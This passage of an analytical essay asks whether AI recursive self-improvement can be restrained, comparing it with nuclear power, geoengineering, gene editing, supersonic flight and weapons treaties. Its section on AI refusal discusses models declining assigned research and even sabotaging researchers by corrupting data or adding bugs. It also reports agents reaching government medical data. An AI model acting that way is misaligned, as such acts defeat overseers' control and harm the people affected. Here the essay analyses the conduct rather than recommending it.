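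Critics think Anthropic's arguments are mostly self-serving. Scientific American reported that the June essay came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares, and that sceptics saw such warnings as business strategy. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but observes that he wasn't worried enough to delay the sale, and that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. In November the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research organisation, attacked the company more harshly in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Its chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of warning the public about extinction while boasting to investors that RSI was its "competitive advantage".

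Tegmark calls this two-faced, but Anthropic's prospectus does warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz still thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The institute also says that in 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause unsafe development, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that it would stop if others did. No one can test that claim until the others stop, so Anthropic risks nothing by making it. Anthropic has told investors that it needs to automate its research to compete. This is better evidence of its plans, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors.

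### Whether AI systems might refuse

AI systems, as well as companies, may be able to hold back. Salib argues that an AI system capable of improving itself might have good reason not to, because, like people now, it couldn't be sure that a more capable successor would share its goals. Training the successor in the same way wouldn't solve this, since training often produces goals that only resemble the intended ones. In one experiment he cites, an AI system received rewards for opening chests, and needed a key for each chest. It learned to collect keys, and when its developers put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. A successor might learn a different wrong goal and compete with the original system for resources.

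Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities. He expects them first to recognise the danger of self-improvement, then to become able to improve themselves, and only later to learn how to make a successor keep their goals. He expects this order because most people can understand the danger, only a few can advance AI, and nobody has worked out how to control an AI's goals. If he is right, systems of roughly human ability would prefer not to improve themselves further until they had solved that last problem. They might also coordinate better than companies do, because they could inspect one another's code or might be copies of the same system.

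Commercial competition is a serious problem for Salib's argument that AI systems would not want to improve themselves. Companies decide what their models work on, and agents at OpenAI and Anthropic already run experiments and speed up training code when researchers ask them to. If a model refused, its developer would probably treat the refusal as a fault and train it out. A developer that respected the refusal would lose ground to rivals with more obedient models. Salib accepts that people could themselves push AI beyond human ability, and his argument excludes systems that don't understand their own goals.

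He also suggests that capable AI systems might stop human researchers by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code. That could slow AI development, but a company whose models did this would already have lost control of them. Anthropic imagines a less hostile version, in which models that can't solve the problem of goals are wise enough to halt development. This would help only if the company listened to them, and it would still have the commercial reasons not to that it has now.

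### Changing the payoffs

The desire for profit explains why leading companies automate as much of their research as they can and why none wants to stop alone. It doesn't guarantee full RSI, because profit depends on what customers will buy and what the law allows. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a government imposes a penalty of more than 1 on any company that automates. A lone automator then gets less than 3, and two automators get less than 0 each, so holding back is better whatever the other company does. If the government catches only half of the companies that break the rule, the penalty has to be more than 2. Even a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated has a reason to obey, as long as it expects to be caught.

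Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. This gives the company a good reason not to sell an unreliable model, but it is a poor safeguard against a catastrophe, because the company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company with $131 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected cost is only about $1.3 billion. If the expected profit from automation is $5 billion, the company will go ahead, although the expected harm is twenty times that profit.

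Legal liability can still restrain research inside a company if the harm spreads outside. Jackson describes a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents targeted other organisations, and in one of them the agents gained access to Australian government medical data. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Doing so could make careless automation expensive without any new law. To stop a careful company from automating as well, a government would need a rule that applies before any harm occurs and also binds the company's competitors.

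## Civilian technologies that were held back or abandoned

In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land. No airline had yet carried a supersonic passenger, and the rule applied to every manufacturer and airline. So a government can restrain a whole industry before a technology is in use. It is harder to tell whether anyone has held back a technology that was worth having, since people abandon most ideas for ordinary reasons.

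### What counts as a case

An abandoned technology is evidence against determinism only if it was feasible, somebody had a strong reason to want it, and something besides cost or technical failure stopped it. Airships don't qualify, because aeroplanes did the same job better. Cost is the hardest of these to judge. If safety rules triple the price of a reactor and a utility refuses to buy one just to save money, the people who wrote the rules have still held the technology back.

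Determinists can explain a missing technology without conceding that anyone chose to do without it. They can argue that it is merely late, that it would never have been profitable, or that something better took its place.

The two main collections of cases both come from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it would have harmed others. A company that drops a drug for fear of lawsuits wouldn't count. The group found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then picked promising ones to investigate. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger finished three case studies, on nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* adds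 about a dozen candidates that nobody at AI Impacts has investigated, such as fracking and the genetic engineering of humans.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compiled a much longer list, with about 160 candidate cases by his count. He said that many needed much more analysis and that his ratings of the strength of restraint were subjective. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, gives examples. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for something like the internet. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving.

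Not all of these cases are examples of restraint. If nobody had thought of the flying shuttle, weavers can't have resisted it. Maas also includes Project West Ford, in which the United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The needles worked in 1963, but communications satellites soon outperformed them.

Ogburn and Thomas started with inventions that people made, whereas AI Impacts and Maas started with ones that people delayed or gave up. Neither approach can show how often people hold back a feasible technology. Maas suspects that his list is too short, because proposals that nobody built end up as footnotes and later observers assume they would never have worked. But someone searching for cases of restraint can just as easily mistake a failed project for one. The main doubt in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*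 is how much any one actor would have gained. The three technologies that Heninger studied were worth hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars to the world, but may have been worth closer to $10 billion to any one actor.

### Nuclear power in the United States

Nuclear power supplies about a fifth of American electricity, but nobody in the country started building a new reactor between 1978 and 2013. Protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s, and their local campaigns grew into national organisations. These never defeated nuclear power in national politics, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Instead, according to *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (AI Impacts, 2023), regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a reactor was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times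 as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The paper leaves open whether activists had planned this or regulators simply had no incentive to get plants built.

To estimate the value forgone, he started with a price of $150 per megawatt-hour for electricity from a new American reactor, of which $120 pays for construction. South Korea builds reactors for a quarter of the American cost, which would reduce the construction share to $30 and the total to $60. Taking other estimates into account, he assumed that under different rules nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal and about the same as gas. If nuclear power supplied another fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, replacing coal would save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year through cleaner air. Replacing gas would save almost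 nothing and prevent about 2,000 early deaths a year.

The coal figures are generous. Coal's share of American electricity had already dropped to 20% by 2022, so the figures assume that reactors would replace every coal plant in the country. The comparison with South Korea also attributes the whole cost difference to regulation, although South Korean builders have had far more practice in recent years.

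American nuclear power is only partly an example of a technology being held back, because there is a strong argument that reactors were abandoned for being unprofitable. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, borrowing became expensive, and utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island. Most of the benefit would also have come from cleaner air, which utilities couldn't charge for. But regulation was part of the reason reactors were unprofitable, and cheap shale gas arrived about thirty years into the gap in reactor construction, too late to explain why it began. France faced the same oil crisis and chose to get most of its electricity from nuclear power.

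Germany's nuclear phase-out is harder for a determinist to explain, because Germany closed reactors that were already working. AI Impacts cites an estimate that electricity from an existing American reactor costs about $29 per megawatt-hour, which is as cheap as electricity from almost any new source. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to shut every German reactor, and the last one closed in April 2023. Economists calculated that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year to running costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. They valued the benefit of avoiding nuclear waste and accidents at about $0.2 billion a year.

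The American gap ended with two reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia. They cost nearly $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion, and were about seven years late, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026). American policy now favours nuclear power, and in 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to license reactors faster. Demand from AI data centres is also improving the economics of small modular reactors, according to *The axis of US decline*, though none was yet supplying the American grid. Guerra and Khlaaf's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that governments are undermining nuclear safety rules for the sake of AI.

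### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. The most discussed method is to release fine particles, such as sulphates, in the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (AI Impacts, 2023) puts the direct cost of a permanent programme at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone might gain around $10 billion a year.

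Climate scientists at first held back solar geoengineering by publishing only one or two papers a year on it. In 2006, Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, broke the taboo by arguing for research, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor experiments were harder to start because most climate scientists remained opposed, governments rarely paid for them, and environmental groups campaigned against each proposal. Heninger counted two attempts between 2010 and 2023, neither of which went ahead. In one, Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021, at first only to test their equipment. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

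This kind of restraint can keep itself going. Governments don't want to use a method that nobody has tested outdoors, and opponents object to outdoor tests because nobody has shown that the method is safe.

The restraint on geoengineering experiments is one of the best cases against determinism. AI Impacts doesn't find it surprising that nobody has deployed geoengineering, because the particles would act within months or years and the costs of warming are not yet very high. Determinists also have a good explanation, since no company can make money by cooling the planet and any country that tried would be blamed for the next drought. But that doesn't explain the lack of research. A balloon experiment costs very little compared with what governments spend on climate policy, and it could help them find out whether they have a far cheaper option. Nor has a better alternative replaced geoengineering,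 since cutting emissions fast enough would cost much more.

It has weakened in the last few years. In April 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets began launching balloons full of sulphur dioxide over Baja California, as Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* describes. Its launches are far too small to affect the climate, which would take millions of tonnes a year, but Mexico announced a ban in response. In 2025 the British research agency ARIA announced a programme that included small outdoor experiments. That September, more than 40 experts warned that geoengineering was extremely unlikely to work and would probably be dangerous, though they mainly discussed schemes for the polar regions. Kaufman's *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (2025) reports the warning but finds scientific opinion shifting the other way. Scientists quoted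 by CleanTechnica (2026) now worry about uncoordinated injections "with no governance framework".

### Cloning people and editing embryos

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by putting the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. Many people expected a cloned baby within a few years, but nobody has produced credible evidence of one. Dozens of countries banned human cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it. The United States has no federal law against human cloning.

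The taboo on human cloning has lasted almost thirty years, which is less impressive given how few people have much reason to break it. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first two monkeys cloned in the same way, after transferring 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers. A clinic with a similar success rate would cause many failed pregnancies for every baby, so a doctor could refuse on safety grounds, whatever they thought of cloning itself. Barnett and colleagues also have a point that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, since the clone of a great physicist starts out as a baby. Infertile couples have other ways to have children. There would probably still be some customers, because an American company already charges about $50,000 to clone a pet dog.

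Heritable gene editing is more tempting. It changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting person can pass on. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues described CRISPR, which made editing DNA cheap and fairly easy. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Congress stopped American drug regulators from considering applications to try it.

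In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, and that one mother had given birth to twin girls. A third child was born later. The fathers had HIV, but fertility clinics can already keep them from infecting their children by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the children to risk for little benefit. The edits also didn't match the natural mutation he had wanted to imitate. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness, but Russian health officials called this premature, and he has not reported a pregnancy.

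The embryo editing that is possible so far has little value, because parents have a better option for most inherited diseases. They can produce several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, test them and choose a healthy one, so only a few couples would need editing. Doctors can also edit the cells of a living patient, as they now do for sickle-cell disease. Editing embryos to lower a child's risk of common diseases or to raise intelligence would be more valuable and more tempting, but it would mean changing many genes at once, which nobody yet knows how to do safely.

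Some investors expect that to change. In 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that its backers included Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, announced similar aims. That May, the main professional societies for gene and cell therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium. If editing many genes becomes safe while the bans remain, heritable editing will be a much better test of determinism than it is today.

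### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, rather than waiting for them to catch the disease. The Oxford Vaccine Group uses such trials because animals' immune responses don't accurately predict people's. AI Impacts thinks challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But the first COVID-19 challenge trial began only in 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines.

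Ethics committees are the main reason that challenge trials are rare. Congress provided for these committees in 1974, after the public learned that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated so they could study the disease. Committee members can expect blame if they approve a trial and a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone will blame them for deaths that a faster vaccine would have prevented.

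A determinist can rightly reply that ordinary trials succeeded in less than a year, and manufacturers might not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier. But governments had strong reasons to want that month, and their rules and customs denied them the chance to gain it. This restraint applied to only one use of challenge trials. Researchers ran at least 60 of them between 1970 and 2018, and *Human challenge trials have never been more popular* (2025), a magazine editorial, argues for more.

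### Supersonic airliners

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a thunder-like boom. In 1964 the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to about eight booms a day for six months, and roughly a quarter of the residents said they could never learn to live with them. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the FAA banned civilian supersonic flight over land. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers at the time couldn't identify an acceptable level of boom, so the agency banned supersonic speeds rather than setting a noise limit. The ban applied even to an aircraft too quiet for anyone to hear. Manufacturers could get permission for test flights but not for passenger services, so they had little reason to develop a quiet supersonic aircraft.

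Concorde, which the British and French governments paid to develop, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn't End With Concorde. It's (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) notes that it halved the flight time between New York and London. Although it could fly at full speed over the ocean, only British Airways and Air France bought it. It burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and most travellers preferred a cheap ticket to a fast one. The ban on supersonic flight over land made matters worse by closing routes such as New York to Los Angeles, but it can't explain why so few airlines wanted Concorde for ocean routes. The determinist's replies about profit and replacement therefore mostly succeed here.

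The ban is still in force more than twenty years after Concorde stopped flying. In June 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, that gave the FAA 180 days to repeal it. The FAA missed that deadline, 3 December 2025, and published its proposal only the following July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The new rule would allow supersonic flight if the pressure of the boom at ground level stayed within 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with nearly 2 for Concorde. Pilots might meet the limit by flying only a little faster than sound, at a height where the air bends the shock wave back up before it reaches the ground. The FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) sets a mid-2027 target for finishing this rule and another on noise around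 airports.

Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, hopes to sell an airliner that flies at 1.7 times the speed of sound. It first ran the core of its prototype engine in November 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*). A month earlier, the chief executive of United Airlines, which has ordered some of the aircraft, said Boom would miss its 2029 target (EconoTimes, 2026, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*). The engine core may reach other buyers first, because Boom also plans to put it in turbines that generate electricity for AI data centres (Kardoudi, 2026, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*).

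### Mirror bacteria and the Asilomar pause

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to make such a cell, argued in the journal Science that nobody should. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without much resistance. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. The scientists thought making one would take at least another decade and asked funders not to support the work unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

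Mirror bacteria fail the first condition for a case, because nobody could make them in 2026. Their value is also modest so far. They could make mirror-image drugs, which the body breaks down slowly, at low cost, but chemists can already make many mirror molecules without a living cell. The 38 scientists want that work to continue. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, gave up her attempt to build a mirror cell. A determinist can fairly say that the real test will come when a laboratory is a year from success. Still, scientists understood the danger while stopping was easy, which Collingridge thought people seldom manage.

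In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments with a technique that already worked. They had learned early in the decade to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists called for a worldwide halt to the riskiest experiments, and laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them.

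The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976 and soon began to relax them as experience made the early fears look exaggerated. In 1978 scientists working with the company Genentech got bacteria to make human insulin, and diabetics could buy it from 1982. Recombinant DNA is now routine in biology and medicine. The determinist is right about this case. Berg and his colleagues had asked for time to work out how to do the experiments safely and never proposed to give them up. The scientists who oppose mirror bacteria want nobody to make them unless someone first shows that they are safe, which is a much harder position to hold once money is at stake.

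### When a delay is long enough to matter

A determinist who calls a technology "merely delayed" can never be proved wrong, because every restraint either has ended or could still end. The length of a delay is more informative than whether the restraint counts as one.

| Technology | Restraint up to 2026 | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest recombinant DNA experiments | 7 months, 1974–75 | Ended |
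| Heritable gene editing | 11 years, since 2015 | One known breach; companies preparing |
| Outdoor geoengineering experiments | 16 years, since 2010 | Weakening |
| Human reproductive cloning | 29 years, since 1997 | Holding |
| New reactors in the United States | 35 years, 1978–2013 | Ended, with two reactors built |
| Supersonic flight over US land | 53 years, since 1973 | In force; repeal proposed |

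In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, Heninger argues that most of the historical evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years, which is weak evidence about whether one could last for 1,000. He thinks a restraint can last that long only if each generation persuades the next to keep it. He also argues that such pauses don't require a police state. For example, American regulators made nuclear plants unattractive to build while the rest of the economy kept growing, though somebody in 1978 who learned that no new plant would open for decades might have expected a war or an economic collapse.

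"Global" is too strong for several of Heninger's examples. France, South Korea and China kept building reactors while the United States didn't, and Concorde flew for 27 years while the American ban was in force. Heninger responds to the worry that research will move abroad by arguing that innovation depends on a few clusters of skilled people, which are hard to rebuild elsewhere. This is plausible for a technology still in the laboratory but, as he acknowledges, less true of one that already works, because other countries can copy the design.

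Even after all the determinist's replies, the strongest counterexamples are Germany's closure of working reactors and the long block on geoengineering experiments. In both cases, people gave up something useful and cheap for well over a decade, with nothing better to replace it. American nuclear power and COVID-19 challenge trials are partial counterexamples. People showed real restraint on cloning and embryo editing, but the temptation was weak. Supersonic airliners would probably have struggled even without a ban.

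Restraint can have large and permanent effects even if it ends. If the reactors that Americans didn't build would have saved 2,000 lives a year, the lower of Heninger's estimates, a gap of 35 years led to about 70,000 more deaths.

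## Weapons that states gave up, limited or kept building

Weapons are a harder test of determinism than reactors or airliners. Germany paid more for electricity when it closed its nuclear plants, but the closures gave its neighbours no military advantage. A state that gives up a weapon has to worry that a rival will keep it. Even so, states have agreed to do without several kinds of weapon. How well they kept these agreements depended largely on how much they wanted the weapon and whether anyone could check compliance.

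### Kennedy's forecast

The United States tested a nuclear bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had followed by October 1964. None of the five has given up its weapons. The determinists were right that somebody would build the bomb once it was feasible, and it happened almost immediately. They would also have expected it to spread widely, as John F. Kennedy did.

Kennedy said in a presidential debate in October 1960 that there were signs that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). In March 1963, when he was president and had a secret Defense Department study to draw on, he told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). He added that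 the number might reach 25 during the 1970s.

| Date | Kennedy's forecast | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |

The last column counts Israel from about 1967, though it has never admitted having the bomb, and India from its first test in 1974. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states: the first five plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa also built nuclear weapons but dismantled them. The first five countries got the bomb within 19 years, the next five took another 42, and no country has joined them in the 20 years since North Korea's first test.

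Kennedy was right that many countries were interested. Maas writes on Verfassungsblog that states started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes. If ten of them produced weapons, between 21 and 28 didn't. Kennedy was also campaigning for arms control, so his warnings may have helped prevent what he predicted.

In July 1963 American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. Atmospheric tests are much easier to detect because fallout travels. Stumpf (1995), then a South African nuclear official, recalled that his country could measure fallout within two weeks of a test in the northern hemisphere. The treaty reduced fallout but did not stop countries from improving their bombs. France and China stayed out of it and kept testing in the atmosphere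 for years. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and nearly all of the later tests were underground.

The nuclear powers did give up some weapons. Maas lists radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and physicist Edward Teller's plans for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. A determinist can fairly reply that a country with thousands of ordinary nuclear weapons would gain very little from either.

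### Treaty, allies and uranium

Most countries that gave up on nuclear weapons had several reasons, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, the five countries that already had nuclear weapons promise to work towards disarmament. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that joining the treaty made a country less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after they tried to account for countries with no interest in such weapons being more likely to join.

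The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't stop every country that signed it from seeking nuclear weapons. Iraq ran a secret programme in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors visited only the sites it had declared. The inspectors learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined.

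A state under an ally's protection may not need its own bomb, and may stop pursuing one if the ally threatens to withdraw that protection. South Korea started a secret programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops, and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. It ratified the NPT in 1975 but gave up the French plant only the following year, after American officials threatened the whole security relationship. The alliance therefore did more than the treaty to restrain South Korea. Sweden had no such alliance and had worked towards a bomb since the 1940s, yet it dropped the idea in the 1960s after years of public argument. A state can therefore give up the bomb without a formal guarantee of protection, though Swedish officers may have expected American help in a war.

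Ukraine got a much weaker promise in return for giving up the nuclear weapons on its territory. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads were in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine sent them to Russia by 1996, after the United States, Britain and Russia assured it in writing that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine might never have been able to use the warheads, but governments that are asked to disarm fear being attacked afterward, as Ukraine was.

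Controls on materials can slow even a government determined to have the bomb. A simple uranium bomb isn't very hard to design, but it is much harder to get tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which contains far more of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. South Africa began building an enrichment plant in 1971 and withdrew the first highly enriched material in January 1978. A chemical accident then interrupted production for almost two years, and Stumpf says the plant's output later limited the country to less than one bomb a year.

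Exporters can lengthen such delays by refusing to sell equipment, but determined buyers find ways round these refusals. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan stole centrifuge technology from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used it to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, writes that Khan's network of suppliers later served Iran and Libya.

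Some of these restraints are weakening. In May 2026, an NPT review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) attributes this to disagreements over Iran's nuclear programme and the US-Israeli war on Iran. Germany and other European countries want French and British nuclear protection as well as American. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February. The world has about 12,200 warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but SIPRI expects the total to start rising again.

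### The country that dismantled its bombs

South Africa's programme began in 1971 as a study of nuclear explosives for peaceful uses such as construction. By 1978, with Cuban troops in neighbouring Angola, the government wanted a deterrent. Stumpf, who chaired the committee that later oversaw the dismantling, describes a three-phase strategy. First, South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If an enemy threatened its territory, it would secretly tell the United States and perhaps others. If they didn't help, it would consider announcing the weapons or testing one. South Africa never went past the first phase.

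Kelley, who was on the IAEA team that inspected South Africa's weapons programme, counts one demonstration device, five complete weapons and one unfinished weapon. He thinks the weapons had little purpose. The armed forces seemed reluctant to accept them, nobody specified how powerful they had to be, and a safety defect left none usable between 1982 and 1988.

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and quickly ordered a plan for dismantling South Africa's nuclear weapons. Cuban troops were leaving Angola by then, and Stumpf says the bombs had become superfluous and even a liability. Others suspect that the white government didn't want to leave them to a black successor. Engineers began taking the weapons apart in July 1990, and the country joined the NPT a year later. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, its first declaration to the IAEA did not mention the past programme. De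 Klerk told parliament about the programme only in March 1993 and invited inspectors to check.

American sanctions had a mixed record in South Africa. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor, so the country made its own in the plant that was to produce material for its bombs. Stumpf says such measures convinced the government that joining the NPT would be worthless without political reform at home. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that sanctions work mainly by deterring countries that haven't started a weapons program, so the countries that end up under sanctions are the ones least likely to give in. If he is right, South Africa's defiance is a poor guide to how well sanctions work in general.

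South Africa's disarmament is still remarkable because the country gave up weapons it had already built and could have kept. But the threat that had justified them was disappearing, and a government with a powerful enemy on its border would have found disarming much harder.

### Biological weapons without inspectors

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The United States had a stockpile, and trials over the Pacific had indicated that germs sprayed from aircraft could infect people across a huge area. But America's nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson also argued that biological weapons were cheap, so perfecting them would show poorer countries how to threaten the United States. Nixon kept defensive research, such as work on vaccines, and the army destroyed its stocks.

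The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it did not set up inspections. When cheating is hard to detect, the penalty has to be large. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where the best payoff was 4, a government that caught only 5% of rule-breakers would need a penalty of more than 20 to deter cheating. A country that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any punishment there, so it had little to fear except embarrassment.

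The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, employed tens of thousands of people and prepared diseases such as anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

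Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed the Americans had really stopped. Nixon's unilateral decision failed to persuade the Soviet Union, partly because the United States had no way to prove that it had stopped. The United States still kept to the decision, and it is hard to find anything it lost as a result. A country with no other deterrent would have taken a much bigger risk by stopping.

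Negotiators worked for years on an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would put companies' secrets at risk without catching violators. American drug companies had an obvious interest in that argument, but inspection is difficult because the tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar problems in verifying limits on military AI and warns that agreements without credible checks may add little security.

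### Chemical weapons with inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas but let countries make it and keep it. Iraq used gas anyway in the 1980s, against Iranian soldiers and against Kurdish civilians at Halabja, where it killed thousands in 1988. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans making and keeping chemical weapons too. Members have to declare their stocks and factories. International inspectors watch the destruction of the weapons and visit ordinary chemical plants that could make the ingredients.

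Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia and the United States missed the 2012 deadline for destroying their shares. The United States was the last country with declared stocks to finish, in July 2023. Members also declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

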